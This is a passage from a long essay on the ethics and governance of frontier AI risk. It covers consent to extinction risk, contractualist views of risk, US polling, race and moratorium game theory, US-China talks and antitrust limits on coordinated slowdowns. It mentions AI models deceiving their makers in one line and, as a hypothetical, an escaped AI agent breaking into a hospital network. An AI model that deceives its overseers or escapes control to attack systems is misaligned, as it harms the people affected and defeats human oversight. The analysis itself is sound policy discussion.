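Present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity. For example, people who see faked videos every day might ignore a genuine warning about a pandemic. Carelessness can also cause both present harms and catastrophes. A company that releases an image tool without adequate blocks may be no more careful with an agent that can hack.

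Many remedies overlap too. Incident reporting, outside audits and whistleblower protection would help against both biased software and models that deceive their makers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such measures whatever AI turns out to be. They do see a conflict over open-weight models, which spread power more widely but which nobody can recall after release, and no compromise on these models would satisfy both sides.

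Specialists' concerns are spread across many risks rather than dividing neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three of 24 AI risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralised power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as the 12.5% expected from random choices.

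### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Their complaint includes the factual claim that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines a version of this claim in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment that draw attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry.

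In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items on one topic (AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits) or, in the control group, none. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

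Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, reading about catastrophe lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.051). No such drop appeared in the third experiment, which included 4,800 people.

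This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and weaker still about governments, because a parliament has limited time for debate, while a participant can give every danger a high score. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

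The record of institutions is mixed. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that autumn, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a grant worth about $440,000 a year, compared with about $110,000 a year in 2021. These examples hardly suggest that concern about present harms collapsed, though they don't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

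Campaigners who warn of an AI catastrophe may need to talk about present harms to persuade the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI more effectively than warnings about extinction.

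## Who may decide to run the risk

The heads of a few companies mostly decide whether to build the next frontier model, and almost everyone else shares the risk without having agreed to it. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares this to a taxi ride. You are in the back with two members of your family when a drawbridge starts to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. That would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but most people have not been given that choice about AI.

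Risking other people's lives can be wrong even when the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman could fix it, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one person. Most of that objection would disappear if the repairman volunteered, even though the expected deaths would be the same.

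Adding up expected gains and losses also works best for repeated choices. A seat-belt law expected to prevent 100 deaths a year will prevent about that many, because luck evens out over thousands of crashes, but it can't even out over a single extinction. A model like Bostrom's may show that the expected gains from launching superintelligence outweigh the expected losses, but it doesn't show that anyone has the right to take the risk.

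### Why people may drive

An absolute right not to be put at risk would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a stranger there will die. Hansson writes that giving everybody a veto over such risks would result in "a society of stalemates".

Ignoring all risks below some cut-off doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that traditional theories of rights treat even the theft of a penny as a violation, so they offer no principled way to choose the cut-off. Tiny risks can also matter when they fall on enough people. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of one product killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

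Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which can sometimes be overridden. A greater total benefit isn't enough to override it, because a factory could then poison its neighbours for the sake of distant customers. Requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car trip. His final rule allows people to expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Without the fairness condition, a society could leave all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that was barely better off than it would be outside society.

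Driving roughly passes this test. Most people who bear the risk also drive or buy goods delivered by road, and insurers compensate victims. People who fear traffic can avoid some of it. Drivers follow public rules that voters can change. Frontier AI does worse in all these respects.

Drivers endanger one another, whereas a few AI companies endanger billions of people who pose no similar danger to them. Hansson allows people to exchange different risks. You might live near a dangerous factory whose products you never buy, while using products from another factory that endangers someone else. AI companies could argue that people who use their models share in the benefits. That is a fair defence of existing models, but people could keep those benefits without a new, riskier model.

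No one could be compensated after extinction, which is why Bostrom and colleagues proposed compensating people in advance. Compensation afterward could work for smaller disasters, such as a breach of a hospital's network. Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that even insurers might be unable to pay for larger ones.

People who refuse to use chatbots still face the risk that somebody else's AI agent will break into their hospital's records. In medicine, informed consent includes the right to say no. Häggström accepts that this standard doesn't fit large engineering projects, because giving everyone a veto would have stopped much of the progress that made people rich. He concludes that AI companies need the *collective* consent of the population, given democratically.

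Governments could supply public rules sooner than the other features. A speed limit sets a level of risk that society has decided to tolerate, but AI has no equivalent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved problems how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harm. Meanwhile, individuals choose their own limits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%.

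Häggström warns against applying a limit on extinction risk to each model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). A sensible limit would have to cover all models from all companies together, and no single company can set one.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains two limits on what counts as reasonable. Objections must come from individuals, so a million small complaints don't add up to a large one. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Contractualism therefore forbids killing one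 man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs.

The theory is harder to apply to risks, because nobody knows in advance who will lose. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Each of ten million people in Jeb's position has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts. Jeb loses his left arm when a piece of debris hits him.

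*Ex ante* contractualists judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. They allow air travel because a one-in-a-million chance of injury is a much smaller burden than giving up flying. *Ex post* contractualists judge a risk by the outcome for whoever is harmed. If ten million people each take that chance, ten injuries are expected and at least one is almost certain. A principle that permits flying must therefore be acceptable to somebody who has lost an arm. That standard would rule out flying and many other ordinary activities.

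Endörfer thinks the ex ante view is callous, despite its more sensible verdict on flying, because it can justify compensating Jeb for the risk he bore but not for the injury he suffered. If losing an arm merits $1 million in compensation, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it merits one dollar. Endörfer argues that the ex post view is less restrictive than critics think, partly because airlines can compensate the people they injure. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, also concludes that contractualists should judge risks ex post.

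Many harms from AI resemble falling debris in that, if enough people use AI, some will certainly lose money to scams or suffer a break-in. On the ex post view, companies need a justification that those victims could accept, and full compensation would be a large part of it.

Extinction differs from aircraft debris because, at a risk of 10%, either everyone dies or nobody does. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. He says ex post contractualists might discount less likely harms, as ex ante contractualists do. Ex post contractualism, though stricter about aircraft debris, could then be no stricter about a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. This strange result suggests that a threshold meant for routine accidents is a poor guide to catastrophes. If both views discount the harm, however, the verdict depends on people's prospects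 beforehand, which differ greatly with age.

### Whether building is in everyone's interest

Bostrom writes that "our individual life expectancy is higher" if someone develops superintelligence reasonably soon. But the break-even risk in his simplest model differs from person to person. For each person it is

1 − (years left without AI / years left with it).

The last column of the table shows how a launch with a 30% risk would change each person's life expectancy, assuming that success adds 20 years to every life.

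| Years left without AI | Years left with AI | Launch helps if the risk is below | Change at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 67% | 11 years more |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 2 years more |
| 70 | 90 | 22% | 7 years fewer |

At a 30% risk, the average person, who has 40 years left, gains two years in expectation, while a child with 70 years left loses seven. A company could truthfully say that the launch was in the average person's interest, but not that it was in everyone's.

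The disagreement nearly disappears if success gives everyone the 1,400 years Bostrom assumes. The threshold is then above 99% for the older person and 95% for the child. But for someone who gets nothing from a launch, such as a villager whom the medicine never reaches, the threshold is zero.

Contractualism doesn't always favour the child. At a 30% risk, she loses seven expected years if the launch goes ahead, but the person with ten years left gives up 11 if it doesn't. If these are the only considerations, the older person has the stronger complaint. Because contractualism compares individual complaints without adding them together, this would be true even if nine children each lost seven expected years for the sake of one older person. At a 50% risk, the child would have the stronger complaint, since she would lose 25 expected years and the older person would give up only five.

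A patient with an incurable disease can fairly say that nobody asked her before delaying her cure, which is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks only builders need permission. But her right to risk her own life, for example by taking an experimental drug, doesn't include a right to risk the child's. She is entitled to a say in the decision, but that doesn't allow a company to decide for her. Contractualists must also consider options between launching now and never launching. If a safer launch in five years, or medicine from narrower AI, would meet most of her need, that might be a compromise both she and the child could accept. Her objection is strongest against a permanent ban, or against a delay that makes nothing safer.

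### Founders, shareholders and governments

Company founders often know more about AI than the officials who might overrule them, but expertise alone doesn't give them the authority to decide. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes this point about a possible superintelligent ruler, which could produce better policies and still have no right to govern. It cites the political philosopher Christiano, who holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. A founder who risks everyone's life on a private estimate doesn't treat them as equals in this way, however good the estimate is.

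Openness alone doesn't entitle a company to decide to run the risk. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic has thought seriously about the principles it publishes for its models, but distinguishes transparency from democratic authorisation. It adds that Anthropic's own research showed that public input was possible and would lead to different principles. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2023 YouGov survey in which 82% of US voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

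Shareholders have an even weaker claim. They agreed to a financial risk, which they can end by selling their shares. Their votes depend on how much stock they own rather than how much danger they face. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that AI companies present their work as important enough to justify private authority over it, while they owe legal duties to investors.

National governments have courts, police and, in democracies, voters who can remove them. Druzin and colleagues think states have a duty to act, but elected officials have often decided against it. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in September 2024, and President Trump later revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing down because he is concerned that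 China would gain an advantage. Few voters chose these officials for their AI policies. Häggström thinks real democratic consent would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who understood it.

Governments can also take such risks in secret. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the US bomb project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and judged ignition very unlikely, though they wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and the public had no chance to object.

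Only a world body could represent everyone at risk. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention was the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but Druzin and colleagues note that it doesn't specifically address extinction. A stronger world body would still represent governments, some of them unelected. For now, national governments have the best claim to decide, because they can make binding rules and citizens can challenge them. But none has the authority to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of foreigners.

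### What surveys show

Recent surveys show what Americans might decide if the choice were theirs. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a poll by the research centre AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked about policies.

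| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | "Slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI | 73% in favour |
| Same | Same | "Immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
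| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same | Same | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Same | Same | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
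| AP-NORC (in Ortutay and Sanders), published October 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Opinion about the speed of AI development looks stable. Almost the same share of people in both polls thought AI was moving too fast, although 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure and AP-NORC's figures leave room for very few undecided people. Opinion about policy depends much more on wording. Support for the same temporary ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Most people who chose the ban over no regulation apparently wanted *some* protection, not a halt in particular.

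Yet 82% of the same sample agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, which is in effect a conditional ban. Respondents may have been more willing to forbid superhuman AI than to forbid every system more powerful than today's. The question's format probably also raised the number, because people tend to agree with survey statements and this one offered no competing policy. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, at least 37% of respondents supported both slow development and an immediate pause (73 + 64 − 100). A person can want a pause followed by slow progress, but the figures don't show which policy people would choose if they could have only one.

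The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from people who had signed up for online surveys, so both sets of results deserve some caution. But other pollsters have found similar attitudes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Days before the November elections, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

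Older people don't seem to want the speed that Bostrom's model recommends for them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Bostrom notes that one reason may be that groups differ in how dangerous they think AI is. The survey question covered AI in general, including job losses and scams, so it doesn't show when older people would want to launch superintelligence. Still, it gives little support for hurrying on their behalf.

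These results support mandatory safety standards and slower development more clearly than a general ban. They also give the US government a good democratic reason to regulate companies on its own territory. But they could not justify a launch, even if the majorities were reversed. A vote to accept a 10% risk of extinction would impose that risk on everyone who voted no and on the roughly 96% of humanity outside the United States. A vote for delay would also harm a minority, including people who may die waiting for a cure, but voters can reverse a delay, unlike an extinction. It is therefore reasonable to require much broader agreement for a launch than for a delay. The 2025 statement calls for "strong public buy-in" but does not specify how large a majority that requires or in which countries.

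## Whether one company or country can hold back alone

Voters who want to delay superintelligence might still think delay is pointless because somebody else would build it anyway. Executives use this argument to explain why they keep building systems they call dangerous, and officials use it to oppose a national slowdown. The argument rests on the factual claim that others would continue if we stopped, and would do it worse, and on the moral claim that this makes it acceptable for us to continue.

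### "If we don't, someone worse will"

People often assume that AI development can't be stopped, without checking whether that is true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently described AI development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal was one of the few people who could have helped bring about a pause, but he said, "I don't think it's going to happen," even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

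Governments that sell weapons make a similar argument. British politicians defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen by saying they gave Britain influence that it used to restrain Saudi bombing. Christensen, in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, points out that this defence depends on what would have happened without the sales. Another country might have supplied the weapons and gained the influence. The Saudis might have fought on with no outside restraint, or they might have had to fight less. Christensen concludes that Britain did not achieve enough good to offset the harm.

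An AI company that justifies its work by saying others would do it anyway needs to compare what would happen with and without it. If it closed, a less careful rival might hire its staff, rent its chips and build the same model by the same date. But the rival might take months longer, or the closure might frighten legislators into acting.

The argument that someone else will do the work if you refuse is strongest when there is only one job to fill. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a laboratory offers an unemployed chemist called George a job developing chemical weapons. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it, so George can slow the work by accepting. A new frontier AI company, however, adds a competitor without keeping anyone else out, and the others may speed up to stay ahead.

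Even if somebody else would build a bad model anyway, that may not justify building it ourselves. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argues that comparing outcomes leaves out integrity, because it matters whether we build the model or somebody else does. That is a good reason for an engineer to refuse work she thinks is wrong. It is less convincing when the stakes are enormous, since few people would admire her for refusing if millions died as a result.

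Another objection is that small contributions to a harm still count. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) summarises a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who imagines 100 bandits robbing 100 villagers, each with 100 beans for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from each plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but together the thefts leave them all hungry. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch. AI companies could similarly share responsibility for a race that none of them started alone.

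Glover also describes "spirals", in which one person's choice changes what others do. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains that someone who judges acts only by their consequences seems unable to condemn an act that makes no difference, even when many such acts together do great harm. But a company can't be sure that stopping would make no difference, because its choice may change what others do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that its closure would lead to a general pause, and that the pause would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. The expected number of lives saved is 0.01 × 0.05 × 8 billion, or 4 million. A company could reply that losing the most careful developer might raise the risk instead, but it would then have to explain why that was more likely.

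The excuse that others would build dangerous systems anyway is therefore sometimes valid, but a company that relies on it should be willing to stop when the others do, and should help to bring that about. Supporting rules that bind everyone is evidence that the company is sincere. If it lobbies against such rules, that is evidence it would have built the systems whatever others did.

### The race as a game

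Game theory can show when two rivals would both hold back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example with two countries, a leader and a follower, that each choose to pause or race. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full control of the technology is worth another 4. They split control equally if they make the same choice. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's result, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that races alone gains full control, so it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. The table shows the leader's result first in each cell.

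| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The leader does better by racing whether the follower pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or races (1.0 instead of 0.6). The follower faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0, although both would do better, at 2.5 each, if both paused.

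The dilemma depends on the numbers assumed. If one country racing alone is as dangerous as two, so that the risk is 40% whenever anyone races, racing alone yields only 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, and neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause. A mutual race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 1.0 by racing and 0.4 by waiting. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, so a government that calls the race inevitable can help to cause it. If the risk from two racers rose above 60% while the risk from one stayed at 40%, each country would do better to pause whatever its rival did.

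### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out these conditions more generally. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing to make it safe removes the risk. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is how far one country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, is 0 if the loser does just as well as the winner and 1 if the winner takes everything.
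- The cost of catastrophe, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

Let P be a country's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. If its rival is pausing, the country does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1.

A larger prize makes racing more tempting, and a country that would probably win anyway gains less by rushing. A similar formula gives the cost at which a country would pause even while its rival raced. For two equally matched countries, the formulas give these thresholds:

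| Situation | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed to pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the lower threshold, both countries race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between the thresholds, either a mutual pause or a mutual race is stable ("Trust"). Above the upper threshold, each country pauses regardless of what the other does ("Safe Harmony").

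Unequal rivals can end up in a fourth situation, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower races. In the winner-takes-everything case with low uncertainty, a leader with an 88% chance of winning will pause even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.4. The follower pauses only once C passes about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

These thresholds are not very high. A government would support a moratorium in all these cases if it thought human extinction was four times as bad as winning was good and trusted an equally matched rival to support one too. But the model's assumptions favor a pause. It assumes that a pause always makes superintelligence safe, and a government that doubted this would have less reason to wait. The model also has only two countries, which each choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would be harder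 with more competitors, and note that a president facing an election may not act in the country's long-term interest.

Seven researchers argue in a paper that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and cite the 2023 open letter, the Bletchley summit and new government safety institutes. Much of this evidence is old, and it includes President Biden's since-revoked executive order. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The paper shows that a moratorium can be in a country's interest if its government values the outcomes in a certain way, but not that governments now value them that way.

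### How long a leader can wait

Gan estimates how long a leading country can stop before its rival overtakes it. In his main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example from published methods. It has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than six months.

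Gan infers from the assumed 12 months that about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. If the follower instead kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months. With as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

A pause by one country can still greatly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in this model. The risk is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone spends 12 months on safety research, and 27% if both pause for those 12 months. The second country's pause adds so little because Gan assumes that whoever finishes first makes the other's programme harmless. Without that assumption, the risk is 99% if both race and 94% if the leader pauses alone. Nobody has explained how the winner would safely shut down a rival's programme.

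The timing of restraint also matters. The monthly risk ceiling from Gan's earlier work lowers the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%. But with a rival racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

A mutual pause can last longer than a unilateral one, but each country has to be able to respond if the other cheats. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. The country that is behind would take 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The gap in capability that inspectors can see stays the same as the pause goes on.

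With the payoffs in the earlier table, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if its rival does and restarts its own programme. Inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching it in time to deter it, because cheating is then worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. But at those odds, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

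As the time to respond shrinks, inspections must become more intensive to keep the same chance of catching a cheat, and so they cost more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and will not spend more than that on inspections. At the cost Gan assumes, inspections exceed that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower becomes able to catch up in less than 6.9 months.

| Assumption | Last month in which both would cooperate |
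|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Agreement never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Agreement never starts |

Gan chose the payoffs and the inspection cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, and the direction of the changes is more useful. Negotiators could make an agreement last longer by making inspections cheaper or by planning for them to become stricter over time. Freezing the number of chips would also help, because in this model the time to respond shrinks only as computing power grows. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would already require monitoring of large collections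 of chips.

The leader's threat to resume racing if the follower cheats must also be believable. If a full race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows this. Under those conditions, Gan finds that an agreement works only between about the sixth and tenth months of a pause, after safety research has made a race less dangerous and before inspections cost too much.

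Gan also treats being overtaken as a disaster, which may be too pessimistic. In his main scenario, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the halted leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting. Losing the lead temporarily is disastrous only if a rival can use its advantage immediately, for example to attack computer networks.

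### What the United States and China have agreed

Chinese developers were some months behind American ones in late 2026, roughly the gap in Gan's scenario. They plan to continue development. Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The US might therefore be able to pause for a few months without losing its lead, but a pause of several years would need Chinese cooperation.

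The United States is trying to slow China's AI development by restricting its access to chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. *The Business Times* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

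In Gan's model, a leader that halts gains about 1.3 months if the growth of the follower's research capacity is halved. It gains 2.9 months if the rate at which its ideas spread is halved, so protecting research secrets may matter more than restricting chips. Both measures would also give inspectors more time. But a follower that expects to lose a race has less to gain from an agreement that preserves the existing gap. If the leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of 50%, the last month of cooperation in Gan's main example moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

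The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents, in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, explains that the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" as a new name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

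Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum safety rules, shortly after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

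| Commitment | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | US fact sheet, September | Any duty to act on what the two sides discuss |
| Channel for AI incidents | US fact sheet, September | A definition of an incident |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports of the November meeting | The rules themselves |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November | A published text and a way to check |

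None of these commitments limits what either country may build or provides for inspections. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network and the breach looked like a deliberate attack. Going further would meet resistance in Washington. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The kind of agreement that Gan models would not need a world authority, but each country would have to let the other inspect its data centres.

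### When companies want to slow down together

A company has less room to hold back than a country. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training by weeks, but with rivals only a few months behind, either would expect to be passed if it waited a year. US antitrust law makes it hard for companies to solve this by slowing down together, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Acting for the sake of safety may not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety.

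Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work doesn't have to wait for one. Both may be right. A company can let evaluators in or delay its own model without consulting anyone, but a shared limit on the speed of development requires an agreement.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers cited public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders. Companies do not usually break the law by independently saying similar things, so the subscribers would have to show that the companies had agreed to act together. Even a weak case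 might lead lawyers to advise executives at different companies to stop talking to one another about safety.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts questioned opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could make clear that companies may share information about dangerous behaviour in their models, since sharing it does little harm to customers. Letting companies agree on release dates would be riskier, because they could use the same talks to keep prices high.

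A law that applied to every company would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than one another. Amodei proposed such a law in November. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would control the rules meant to restrain it. His worry is reasonable where rules burden newcomers more than the companies that helped write them. But a required wait before using a new frontier model for AI research would mainly burden the leading companies.

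## How ethical analysis turns into safeguards

Lawmakers who regulate frontier AI have to choose rules while people still disagree about the underlying moral questions. Ethical analysis will probably not end those disagreements in time, but it can help people write rules that they accept for different reasons.

Turning a moral claim into a working safeguard usually takes five steps. Someone has to identify who could be wronged, state a principle that would protect them, turn the principle into a rule that others can test, give somebody the power to enforce it, and revise it as circumstances change. For example, a facial recognition system might lead police to arrest an innocent woman because she looks like a suspect. The principle could be that a machine should never decide alone whom to arrest. A rule that two trained people must each confirm the match would be easier for an inspector to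 check than a rule to "keep a human involved", which an officer could satisfy by approving every match without looking.

People can take some of these steps without sharing a moral theory. Bostrom and colleagues suggest asking how unusual circumstances should change whatever view a person already holds. Whatever a government normally spends on preventing accidents, it has reason to spend more when one accident could kill everyone. This method shows which way to adjust a policy but not how far. Two people can agree that a model needs more testing than ordinary software and still disagree about whether it needs two months or two years.

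### The 14-day rule

In the 1980s, a British committee had to choose an exact number. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. IVF often produced more embryos than doctors could use, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones. Some people thought an embryo had the same right to life as a child, while others saw it as a collection of cells. In 1982, the government asked a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, what the law should be.

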